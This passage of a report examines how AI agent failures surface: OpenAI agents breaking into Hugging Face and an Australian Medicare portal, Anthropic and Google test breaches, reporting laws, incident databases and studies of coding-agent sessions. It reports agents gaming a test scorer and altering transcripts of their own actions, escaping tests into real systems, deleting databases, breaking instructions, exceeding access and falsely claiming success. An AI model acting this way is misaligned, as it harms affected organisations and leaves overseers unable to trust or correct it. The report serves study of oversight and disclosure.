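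Further details came out under pressure over the next five weeks. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence and to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face published its postmortem on 29 July. OpenAI's 37-page report followed on 26 August, together with a 91-page analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Forlini points out that Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's report was almost all text and omitted the instructions its staff had given the agents.

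The outside analysis, by METR and Redwood, corrected part of OpenAI's first account. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke in to obtain solutions to the test they were taking. METR and Redwood read the agents' transcripts and concluded that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI commissioned the analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, but it also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, without which nobody outside the company could have made the correction.

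### Australia's Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and OpenAI had given the agent a research question about medical spending. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

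Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises the best source for the chronology, nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The access took place early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw the message until the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the access nine days after the email.

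Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes his complaint about the delay and his promise that investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the breach. The emails show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it first. That worry may well have hastened the press conference, though the government would have struggled to keep the breach quiet for long once several agencies knew.

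Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed when a committee member suggested that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also told the committee that staff had treated the matter as technical and so had written to their technical counterparts.

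Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then OpenAI's security team had had the incident on file for about three weeks. Altman may not have known about it, but the meeting makes OpenAI's explanation look weaker because it gave the company a chance to tell someone more senior than the person who checks the tip-off inbox.

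### Anthropic, Google and the length of the delays

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). None of the organisations had publicly accused Anthropic before the disclosure.

Google's case is the least well documented. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, briefly mentions that Google's Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Google confirmed it in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The Ukrainian article says this is considered the first known case of a model leaving a test and entering real systems, which is doubtful because Anthropic's breaches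 go back to April.

| Case | When it happened | When the owner knew | First public account | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Peak 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by the victim | 3 days after the peak |
| Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | 24 September, by the government | 97 days |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Not public | 30 July, by the owner | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
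| Google's test | May | Not public | September, by a newspaper | 3 to 5 months |

The public heard within days when the victim noticed the intrusion and decided to publish, and after three months or more in every other case. Hugging Face's disclosure was the fastest even counting from 8 July, when the main attack began. Four cases are too few for an average to mean much.

The 97 days of the Medicare case fall into three periods. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the breach. For another 29 days, it had a record of the breach but told nobody in the Australian government. The last 14 days passed between the email and the press conference. OpenAI could have shortened the second period by writing sooner, which Kwon says it now does. When it found another incident, involving the state of New South Wales, it alerted the state government within 48 hours.

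### What an outside victim changes

Hugging Face could disclose the intrusion first because it had its own evidence, a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It did not need records from OpenAI or an agent's account of its own actions, and no employment contract or settlement required it to stay silent. It also had users to protect, and its announcement advised them to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

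It also published before it knew that the intruder belonged to one of its own customers. Nobody can tell whether it would have published as quickly if OpenAI had contacted it first and asked for time. After the company learned of the connection, Delangue said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, and OpenAI's announcement included his praise for the two companies' collaboration. He still pressed for the details.

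Services Australia was also an outside victim, but this did not lead to disclosure at first because the agency had not noticed anything. Logs help expose an agent only if someone reads them. Hugging Face's monitoring used AI to sort its security alerts, and staff followed up on what it flagged.

Victims can also prefer silence, since a company that admits another company's agent got into its systems has to explain its weak security to its own customers. In late July OpenAI wrote that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. It did not name the services and said it was notifying their owners directly. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Most have apparently made no public statement. Some may have had little to report,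 since an agent that read one account did much less harm than the intrusion at Hugging Face.

The people harmed by most business agents have little or no record of what the agent did. The car rental firms that used PocketOS were harmed, but their computers recorded nothing about the agent, and a support bot's customer has a record of only one conversation.

### Does one disclosure lead to another?

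A well-publicised failure gives other companies reason to search their old records for similar cases. Before then, such a search is expensive and likely to find only bad news. Afterwards, the companies know what to look for, and they risk looking much worse if an outsider finds a similar case first.

OpenAI told Information Age, in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that an extensive review begun after the Hugging Face attack had turned up the activity on Australian websites. The dates are consistent with this account, since OpenAI admitted to the attack on 21 July and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. The breach happened before the Hugging Face attack and might still be unknown if that attack had not led to the review.

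Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission, though the earliest had happened about three months before. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that in the wake of the Hugging Face attack the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government websites and found none. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI's trouble also prompted the search behind Anthropic's earlier disclosure. However, Anthropic could have been investigating already, and it has an interest in appearing to have looked promptly.

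On the present evidence, Google's case does not support the idea. Google confirmed its own incident only after two months of headlines about OpenAI and Anthropic, and after a newspaper had reported it. Google may have searched in July, found the case and decided not to announce it, or it may have known since May. Either way, the example of competitors may not be enough to make a company disclose a failure it knows about.

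Searching is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models examine about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review went back to November 2025. Many deployers could not do even a small search of this kind, because they would have deleted the logs. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and a business that kept them only that long could not search nearly as far back.

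### Legal duties to report

Kwon's company wrote to Services Australia voluntarily. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and that both said they would welcome a law requiring it. Several laws elsewhere already require reports of some AI failures.

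| Law | Who must report, and what | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems: serious incidents | National authorities, within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk": serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | No routine publication |
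| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models: safety incidents | A state office, within 72 hours | Annual reports by that office |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data: breaches likely to put people at risk | The data-protection authority, within 72 hours | No routine publication |

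Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that Article 73 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but that the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until they begin, Article 73 probably has little practical effect.

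SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Its "critical safety incidents" are mostly cases where a stolen or uncontrolled model injures or kills someone, or where a catastrophic risk comes about. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

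The Hugging Face attack might fall under that last category, since METR and Redwood found that the agents had altered transcripts of their own actions. But the agents did so to fool a test's scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that shows a higher risk of catastrophe. If the incident did qualify, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so Californians could not request a copy to find out whether OpenAI had filed one.

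### Four earlier cases under these laws

All four cases below took place before Article 73 applied and SB 53 came into force. Even if the laws had applied earlier, they would have required very little.

**Replit.** A coding agent for building business apps is not a high-risk system under the AI Act, and losing a database that was restored the next day would hardly count as serious harm to property. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply, because Replit was not known as a developer of frontier models and nobody was in danger. European data-protection law comes closest to requiring a report. It treats accidental destruction of personal data as a breach, and the database held records on more than a thousand executives. If that law covered the data, Replit would have had to tell SaaStr, and SaaStr would have had to decide whether the people in the database were at risk. It could reasonably have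 decided that they were not, because the records were restored within a day. Any report would have gone to a data-protection authority, which would not normally have published it.

Cursor's support bot invented a rule about devices. The false answer exposed no personal data, injured nobody and was far from a serious incident. None of these laws would have required Cursor to report it, however many customers it misled.

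Air Canada had no duty to tell a regulator that its chatbot had given wrong advice about bereavement fares, or to find the other passengers who had read the same answer. Moffatt's loss was a matter for a tribunal. There is also some doubt about whether the chatbot was an AI system of the kind these laws cover.

**Kiro.** None of the laws in the table would have required a report of this outage, even though it lasted 13 hours. Amazon may count as a frontier developer because it trains its own large models, but the deletion of a billing tool's environment endangered nobody, and no account of the outage mentions lost or exposed personal data.

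Meta's Sev 1 incident is more relevant to data-protection law than any of these, because employees could see user data they were not authorised to see. Under European law, unauthorised access is a breach even if it happens inside the company. Meta would have had to assess the risk to users, and to notify its Irish supervisory authority if the data concerned Europeans and the risk was more than slight. It may have done so, but such a notice would not ordinarily have been made public.

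American data-breach laws generally cover unauthorised access to sensitive details such as Social Security numbers, so a deletion would not trigger them. When a breach affects more than 500 California residents, the state's attorney general posts the company's notice online. If an agent leaked customers' identity documents, the incident would therefore be more likely to appear in a public register than a deletion that destroyed a business, though the notice might not mention the agent.

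### What Australia plans to change

Australia may go further and make reporting mandatory. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach, and it plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents". The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In October a parliamentary committee had gone beyond that by recommending that independent experts be placed inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

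The word "misaligned" could make the Australian duty much broader than the existing ones. Information Age defines misalignment as AI systems taking actions that their users did not intend. The Replit deletion would meet that definition, and so might the Kiro deletion if the engineer had not meant the agent to go so far. Parliament may define the term more narrowly, and it may exempt companies that sell products built on other companies' models. If it does neither, the duty will produce a large number of reports about deleted files.

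A deadline would also solve only part of the problem. If a rule had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to give notice of the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the rule would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI found the breach. It might even make things worse, because a company that must report whatever it discovers has a reason to look less hard. A law could address this by also requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep logs.

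### Confidential or public reports

Lawmakers also have to decide who can read the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. It separates the design question of whether reporters are anonymous from that of whether a regulator or another agency receives the reports.

Confidentiality makes people more candid. In American aviation, a pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lesson. The aviation regulator does not use these reports to punish honest errors. A company is likewise more willing to admit that its agent ignored an instruction if the admission won't be published or used in a lawsuit. The two cases that companies gave METR anonymously are a small example. Australia seems to be considering a milder incentive, which would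 give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time.

Some evidence is also unsafe to publish. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought and other sensitive material because contributing is voluntary. That material may contain customers' personal data or describe an unfixed weakness. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that attackers could target the reporting system itself. A confidential collection of such reports would be worth stealing, so it needs protection too.

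Public reports let people outside the company and the regulator check the account, as METR and Redwood did when they corrected OpenAI's first explanation. They also reach people the regulator has not thought of, such as any other passengers Air Canada's chatbot had misled.

Publicity also prompted the summer's searches. OpenAI's admission was on the front pages before Anthropic announced its breaches. If OpenAI had told only a Californian agency, Anthropic would have had no warning unless the agency passed one on. An authority that receives confidential reports can circulate anonymous alerts, but it has to read the reports promptly and recognise which ones matter. OpenAI's email spent a day and a half in the Services Australia inbox, which is a reason for caution about relying on authorities to do this.

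Much of the conflict disappears if an authority receives the full record in confidence and publishes a short factual account once the weakness is fixed. The company would lose some privacy and would probably be less candid, but the most sensitive evidence would stay protected. The account would have to cover the failure as well as the remedies. After the Medicare breach, Australia published its review's 18 recommendations but withheld the findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

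## What the public collections of agent failures contain

Two general databases of AI incidents list well-known agent failures such as Replit's, and a newer registry covers agents specifically. A research team has also gathered complaints about coding agents from the places where programmers report bugs. The totals in these collections differ widely because they draw on different sources and define failure differently.

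### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but its editors decide what to do with it. In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 published reports about them, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules for the database's editors. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. If it describes an event already in the database, the editor attaches it to that entry. Otherwise, the editor can create a new entry if there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system helped to cause it, and somebody suffered harm or nearly did. At least one source must support the essential facts. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have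 happened in much the same way without the AI system.

Editors prefer a primary document, such as a regulator's notice, and then independent reporting. They use a first-hand social media post as a last resort, when it is the only direct evidence and somebody can preserve or corroborate it. The editors record what sources allege and do not investigate events themselves, which is why many of their titles contain the word "reportedly".

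These rules exclude many real failures. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it. An outage qualifies only if it had a documented serious effect, such as a material financial loss, so Kiro's 13-hour interruption of a billing tool probably wouldn't qualify. A near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so an agent's attempt to delete a database normally doesn't qualify if the agent's own built-in safeguard stopped it.

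There are also more publicly known events than entries, because when the same system causes similar harm again for similar reasons, the editors can list the new event as a "variant" of the first one. Agent failures in the database are even harder to count, because editors apply the agent tag only if the evidence shows that the system carried out consequential steps through tools or delegated authority. Editors also don't have to research the systems behind older entries, so some older entries about agents may lack the tag.

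Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories are probably overrepresented, and that harms inside private organisations may be underrepresented.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents almost entirely without editors. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service called Event Registry goes through more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that mention AI into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated events. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as severity, using three articles from highly ranked outlets. About 1,000 groups go through this process each day. The OECD gives two figures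 for how many entries result each day: around 10 and an average of 30.

The OECD does not verify what the articles report. The model writes its summary when the entry is created, and the monitor adds articles for only four days. If the monitor picked up the story of the Swedish television season, Priestley's article, published five days later, would have come too late to be added. The OECD says late articles are likely to become a separate event.

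The OECD's monitor currently includes only failures that news outlets have covered. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit cases and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

The Replit case shows how machine-written entries can be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* classifies the case as an incident partly because of "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had his data back the next day. The four-day limit probably doesn't explain the mistake, since Lemkin announced the recovery before most of the press had covered the story. Either the articles the model read left out the recovery, or the model added the word "permanent" itself. The case still belongs in the monitor, because the agent did delete a live database, but anyone using such entries to estimate the damage agents do would overstate it.

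A human editor did somewhat better in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, which states that the agent wrongly called a rollback impossible, "delaying recovery". That wording implies that there was a recovery, but the entry also refers to "significant data loss" and never makes clear that the data was restored. Its five sources are all press articles rather than Lemkin's own posts.

The OECD entry on Meta's Sev 1 incident has a different fault. The model justified the label by citing agents that attacked company systems and stole data, but Meta's agent did neither. Those episodes come from elsewhere in the article the model was summarising.

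The two databases can also give very different totals for the same subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database, and 141 from AIAAIC, which is also curated by hand. The way the researchers removed duplicates may explain some of the 24-fold difference between the two databases, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The OECD itself treats its numbers as a measure of press attention. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of the coverage changes.

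### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry because the general databases don't consistently record details that matter for agents, such as what the agent could do and who or what triggered it. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, researchers' and vendors' disclosures, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and, after merging 115 duplicates, had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. One person labelled the records and a second checked them all, but the second could see the first's labels, so the check does not show whether two people working independently would have agreed.

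The most useful label is "realized harm", which applies only if a real party suffered a real consequence. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. The registry lists this as a demonstrated weakness instead, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

The registry also sorts its records by how each event came to light:

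| Disclosure class | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: real attacks or attempted attacks | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failures: no attacker involved | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosures: weaknesses reported in products | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Of the 487 agent incidents in the registry, 285 are weaknesses that somebody reported or demonstrated, and only five of those harmed anyone. Another 110 involve an attacker. The remaining 92 are safety failures, which include the cases that resemble Replit's, but nearly half of the 92 have little to do with language models.

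Thirty-eight of the 92 are safety failures in which a generative system acted by itself. Kumar and colleagues do not state this total, but it is the sum of four categories in their appendix: four failures by assistants, one by an agent that needed approval, 17 by semi-autonomous agents and 16 by fully autonomous ones. Of these 38 failures, 34 caused actual harm. Another 44 of the 92 involve physical machines that run on other kinds of AI. In the remaining ten, the AI system did not itself act, for instance because a person acted on what it had written.

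Fewer than one in twelve of the records found in a search of 17 kinds of source describe a generative agent that went wrong without an attacker. Of these 38 records, 34 involve harm, but people seldom publish accounts of harmless failures, so this share does not show that such failures usually hurt someone.

The figure of 38 is also uncertain because it can be unclear whether the agent or a person acted, as in Meta's Sev 1 incident. Kumar and colleagues mark 113 of their 487 records as debatable on this point.

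### How the mix of sources shapes the numbers

Among the registry's 336 records of generative systems that acted, 8% of those about assistants involve realized harm, against 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. The registry's makers warn readers not to conclude from this that autonomy makes agents several times more dangerous. The two groups contain different kinds of records. Of the 83 records about assistants, 76 are disclosed or demonstrated weaknesses, while 33 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents are real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure classes, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. The adjustment is rough because some groups contain only one or two cases of a class. Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous, but these records are not enough to show whether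 it does.

A few prolific publishers also have a large effect on the share of records that involve realized harm. One independent security-research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involves realized harm. The ten most prolific sites supplied about half of the records. If Kumar and colleagues leave those ten sites out, the share with realized harm rises from 24% to 40%.

The warning that "counts track who publishes" means that a vendor with a well-organised programme for disclosing weaknesses will have more records than one that fixes them quietly. Successful safeguards rarely appear in the records, since there is usually nothing to announce. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information about how any safeguards performed.

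The registry's compilers also have a commercial interest. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it benefits if agents look dangerous. They planned a corrections process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they closed the catalogue. The registry stresses that most of its records involve no harm, which partly answers the concern, because a company that only wanted to alarm customers would be unlikely to emphasize this. Outsiders can less easily check how the compilers chose which events to look for.

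### Failures that developers report on GitHub

Programmers report faults publicly on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Projects there can have an issue tracker, a list where users describe what went wrong. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues from the trackers of 13 AI coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They were looking for safety failures, which they defined as unintended harm during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. A vote among three language models narrowed the issues to 789 possible safety failures. Three people then read those and confirmed 547, rejecting set-up mistakes, requests for new features and bugs with no operational impact.

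An issue could receive several labels. In 221 of the 547 issues, the agent broke an explicit instruction or limit. It irreversibly deleted something in 134, got around an access restriction in 100, and in 86 it claimed without evidence to have done something. More than 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring a system. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the issues, nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity.

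Some of these reports describe failures that would probably never have reached a newspaper. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and didn't warn the developer about the cost. Nothing crashed, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost roughly $30.

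In another case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without changing any existing code. According to the developer, the agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely claimed to have reversed the change.

The severity ratings need careful reading because "critical" covers both the loss of thousands of lines of working code and that $2,400 bill. Some of the 547 failures did no lasting damage. In one, an agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file and proposed deleting and rebuilding a working login system.

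The study is less reliable on causes. The researchers' most common explanation, given for 244 issues, is that the agent put too little weight on the user's instructions. But they usually had only the user's account, and users often left out their exact prompts. Part of the evidence is what agents wrote about themselves, including one that said it had "tried to blame the user". Such statements are as hard to check as the PocketOS agent's confession. The researchers concede that the model's mistakes are difficult to separate from those of the software around it. They tried with 15 issues, and attributed nine to the model and six to the software.

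Al Hasan and Biswas also compared the issues with 185 research papers on the safety of AI-written code. None of the papers dealt with the irreversible deletions that 134 users had reported. Ten dealt with copyright violations, which only one issue mentioned. Users were complaining about what agents did to their systems, which researchers had studied less than the code that models write.

### Why the totals differ

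| Collection | Where the cases come from | What gets in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published reports, which anyone can submit | Harm or near harm that an AI system helped to cause | Over 750 incidents in 2024, for all kinds of AI |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Actual or plausible harm, in the judgement of language models | 10 or 30 new entries a day, for all kinds of AI |
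| Registry by Kumar and colleagues | 17 kinds of public source | Agent failures, attacks and weaknesses, with or without harm | 487 records, including 38 failures of generative agents without an attacker |
| GitHub study by Al Hasan and Biswas | Issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools | Failures in ordinary use that had operational effects | 547 issues |

Adding these numbers together would count some failures more than once. The Replit deletion, for example, appears in the first three collections, and Kumar and colleagues used incident databases as one of their sources.

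The registry's 38 cases and the GitHub study's 547 all involve generative AI that went wrong without an attacker. The GitHub study has about 14 times as many cases, even though it covers only coding tools and the registry covers many kinds of agent. Part of the difference is that the GitHub study also counts failures that users caught in time, but the difference in where the cases were found probably explains more of it.

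Programmers routinely report faults in public as part of their job. Reporting a fault takes a few minutes, does not require an audience or a journalist, and may lead to a fix. Office workers have no equivalent. If an agent sends a client the wrong figures, the employee who notices will tell a manager or the IT department. Customers complain about a support bot to the company that runs it. These reports and complaints may leave written records, but researchers can't search them.

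The public record therefore contains many failures of coding agents, and would even if agents in accounting or customer service failed just as often. If accounting software had a public tracker, someone would probably have published a similar study of accounting agents.

### Counts without a denominator

The collections are good evidence that a kind of failure occurs. A single well-documented case refutes the claim that an agent will never ignore an explicit instruction, and 221 reports make it implausible that such cases are freak events. The collections can also reveal gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker has hidden an instruction in something the agent reads. An agent could pass all of these tests and still delete a live database while trying to be helpful.

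The public collections cannot show how often agents fail, because that would require knowing the total number of agents, tasks or sessions. Al Hasan and Biswas's 547 issues make up about 3% of those they collected, but this is a share of complaints, and most tasks that go well produce none. The number of failure labels in their data roughly doubled between June and July 2025, from 47 to 100. Growth in the use of coding agents is at least as likely an explanation as a drop in their reliability.

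For the same reason, readers cannot tell from the counts whose product is worse. Suppose one vendor's agent has run ten million sessions and has 50 published failures, while a rival's has run 100,000 and has five. The first vendor has ten times as many entries but only a tenth as many published failures per session. Even these rates would be misleading if one vendor's customers were freer to disclose failures than the other's.

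A company's total can also change without any new incident when editors merge two names for the same company, as Atherton and McGregor note. They advise against treating counts as safety rates unless there is a defensible denominator, and Kumar and colleagues say that their registry does not support ranking vendors. A buyer who chose the agent with the fewest entries might be choosing the vendor that discloses least.

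## What can be inferred about failures that never surfaced

Session logs and surveys can record agent failures that nobody chose to publicise. A log of a coding session includes mistakes that the developer corrected and forgot, and a manager can admit to an incident in an anonymous survey without talking to a reporter. Like the public collections, these sources are not random samples of business use, but they include many failures that the collections miss.

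### What developers corrected in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues took their sessions from two sources. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's chats with a coding agent as text files. Some developers store these files alongside their code in public GitHub repositories, and the researchers collected all they could find on 30 April 2026. The other 5,785 came from developers who used a logging tool called Entire.io and agreed to make their logs public. The oldest sessions date from September 2024. Where the log records which agent the developer used, it is usually Cursor or Claude Code.

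The researchers counted a "misalignment" only if the developer corrected the agent or complained in the chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted possible episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of them because the quotations did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted about 93%.

GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode:

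| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| Did more than the developer had asked for | 10% |
| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could have several labels.

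Developers often had to correct their agents, with about 13 episodes per 100 developer messages in code editors and about five on the command line, where developers tend to delegate bigger jobs. The chat showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91%, the developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%. For the remaining episodes, the log does not show whether anybody fixed the problem.

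In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. In another 8.4%, the agent did easily reversible damage to code or a system. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to undo.

One of the 11 resembles the Replit deletion. A developer wanted to let people log in without a password, and the agent repeatedly changed the setup of the service that held the user accounts. The developer complained to the agent in the chat, not to the press, writing with a lot of swearing that it had destroyed existing user data, and later that its next change would have deleted the accounts again.

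Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, but that figure is uncertain. GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, and the two human labellers agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they reported only that hard-to-undo damage stayed below 2% of episodes, which would allow a rate many times higher than 0.07%. A developer could also have discovered the damage after the chat ended.

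Tang and colleagues warn that their sample favours early adopters and under-represents private projects and use inside organisations. This could bias the results in either direction. Code review, backups and colleagues who catch mistakes may reduce the damage at a company, but its agents may also be able to reach customer records and live servers, whereas a hobby project has little to destroy. Developers who knew that their logs would be public may also have held back the most embarrassing sessions.

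The command-line sessions may be a better guide to companies that delegate whole jobs to agents. In these sessions, 8% of the damaging episodes affected something outside the project, such as a cloud service, compared with 2% in code editors. Even so, the study is much better evidence that developers routinely have to correct coding agents than of how often a company's agent does serious harm.

A false claim of success entered the count only if the developer noticed it. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or making false reports, rather than writing faulty code. If that trend continues, agents will make fewer mistakes per message, but a larger share of those mistakes will be ones a busy person can overlook.

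### What companies admit in surveys

The most independent surveys are not specifically about agents. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. Roughly 8% of the organisations reported AI-related incidents, about the same as a year earlier. McKinsey sells advice on AI, but it has less to gain from a high incident count than a company that sells protection against incidents.

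The wording of the question probably matters a great deal. CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI* describes another survey by the same firm, in which 51% had experienced at least one negative consequence from AI and 30% had problems with inaccuracy. The two samples differ, but a manager who finds a wrong figure in a report may well call it a negative consequence without thinking of it as an incident.

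ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of them. In its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators, while 27% had little or none. The preview gives no figures for losses, but the responses suggest that many organisations would struggle to trace a failure after noticing it. ISACA sells training in AI governance, so it has some interest in finding gaps.

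The sponsors of surveys that deal directly with AI agents tend to be companies that sell security for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* covers a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) carried out for Cequence. Zenity paid for the survey in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and helped write its questions. Token Security did the same for Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). Rubrik, which sells data recovery and tools for undoing agents' mistakes, supported Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026).

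| Survey | Sample | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| EMA, for Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders at firms with at least 1,000 employees | 65%: an agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access (29% with measurable impact, 36% a near miss) |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | 53%: agents exceeded their intended permissions |
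| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | 65%: at least one agent-related incident in the past year |
| Economist Enterprise, with Rubrik | 804 senior managers at firms with revenue of at least $500 million, all running agents, December 2025 to January 2026 | 98%: a disruptive agent-related incident |

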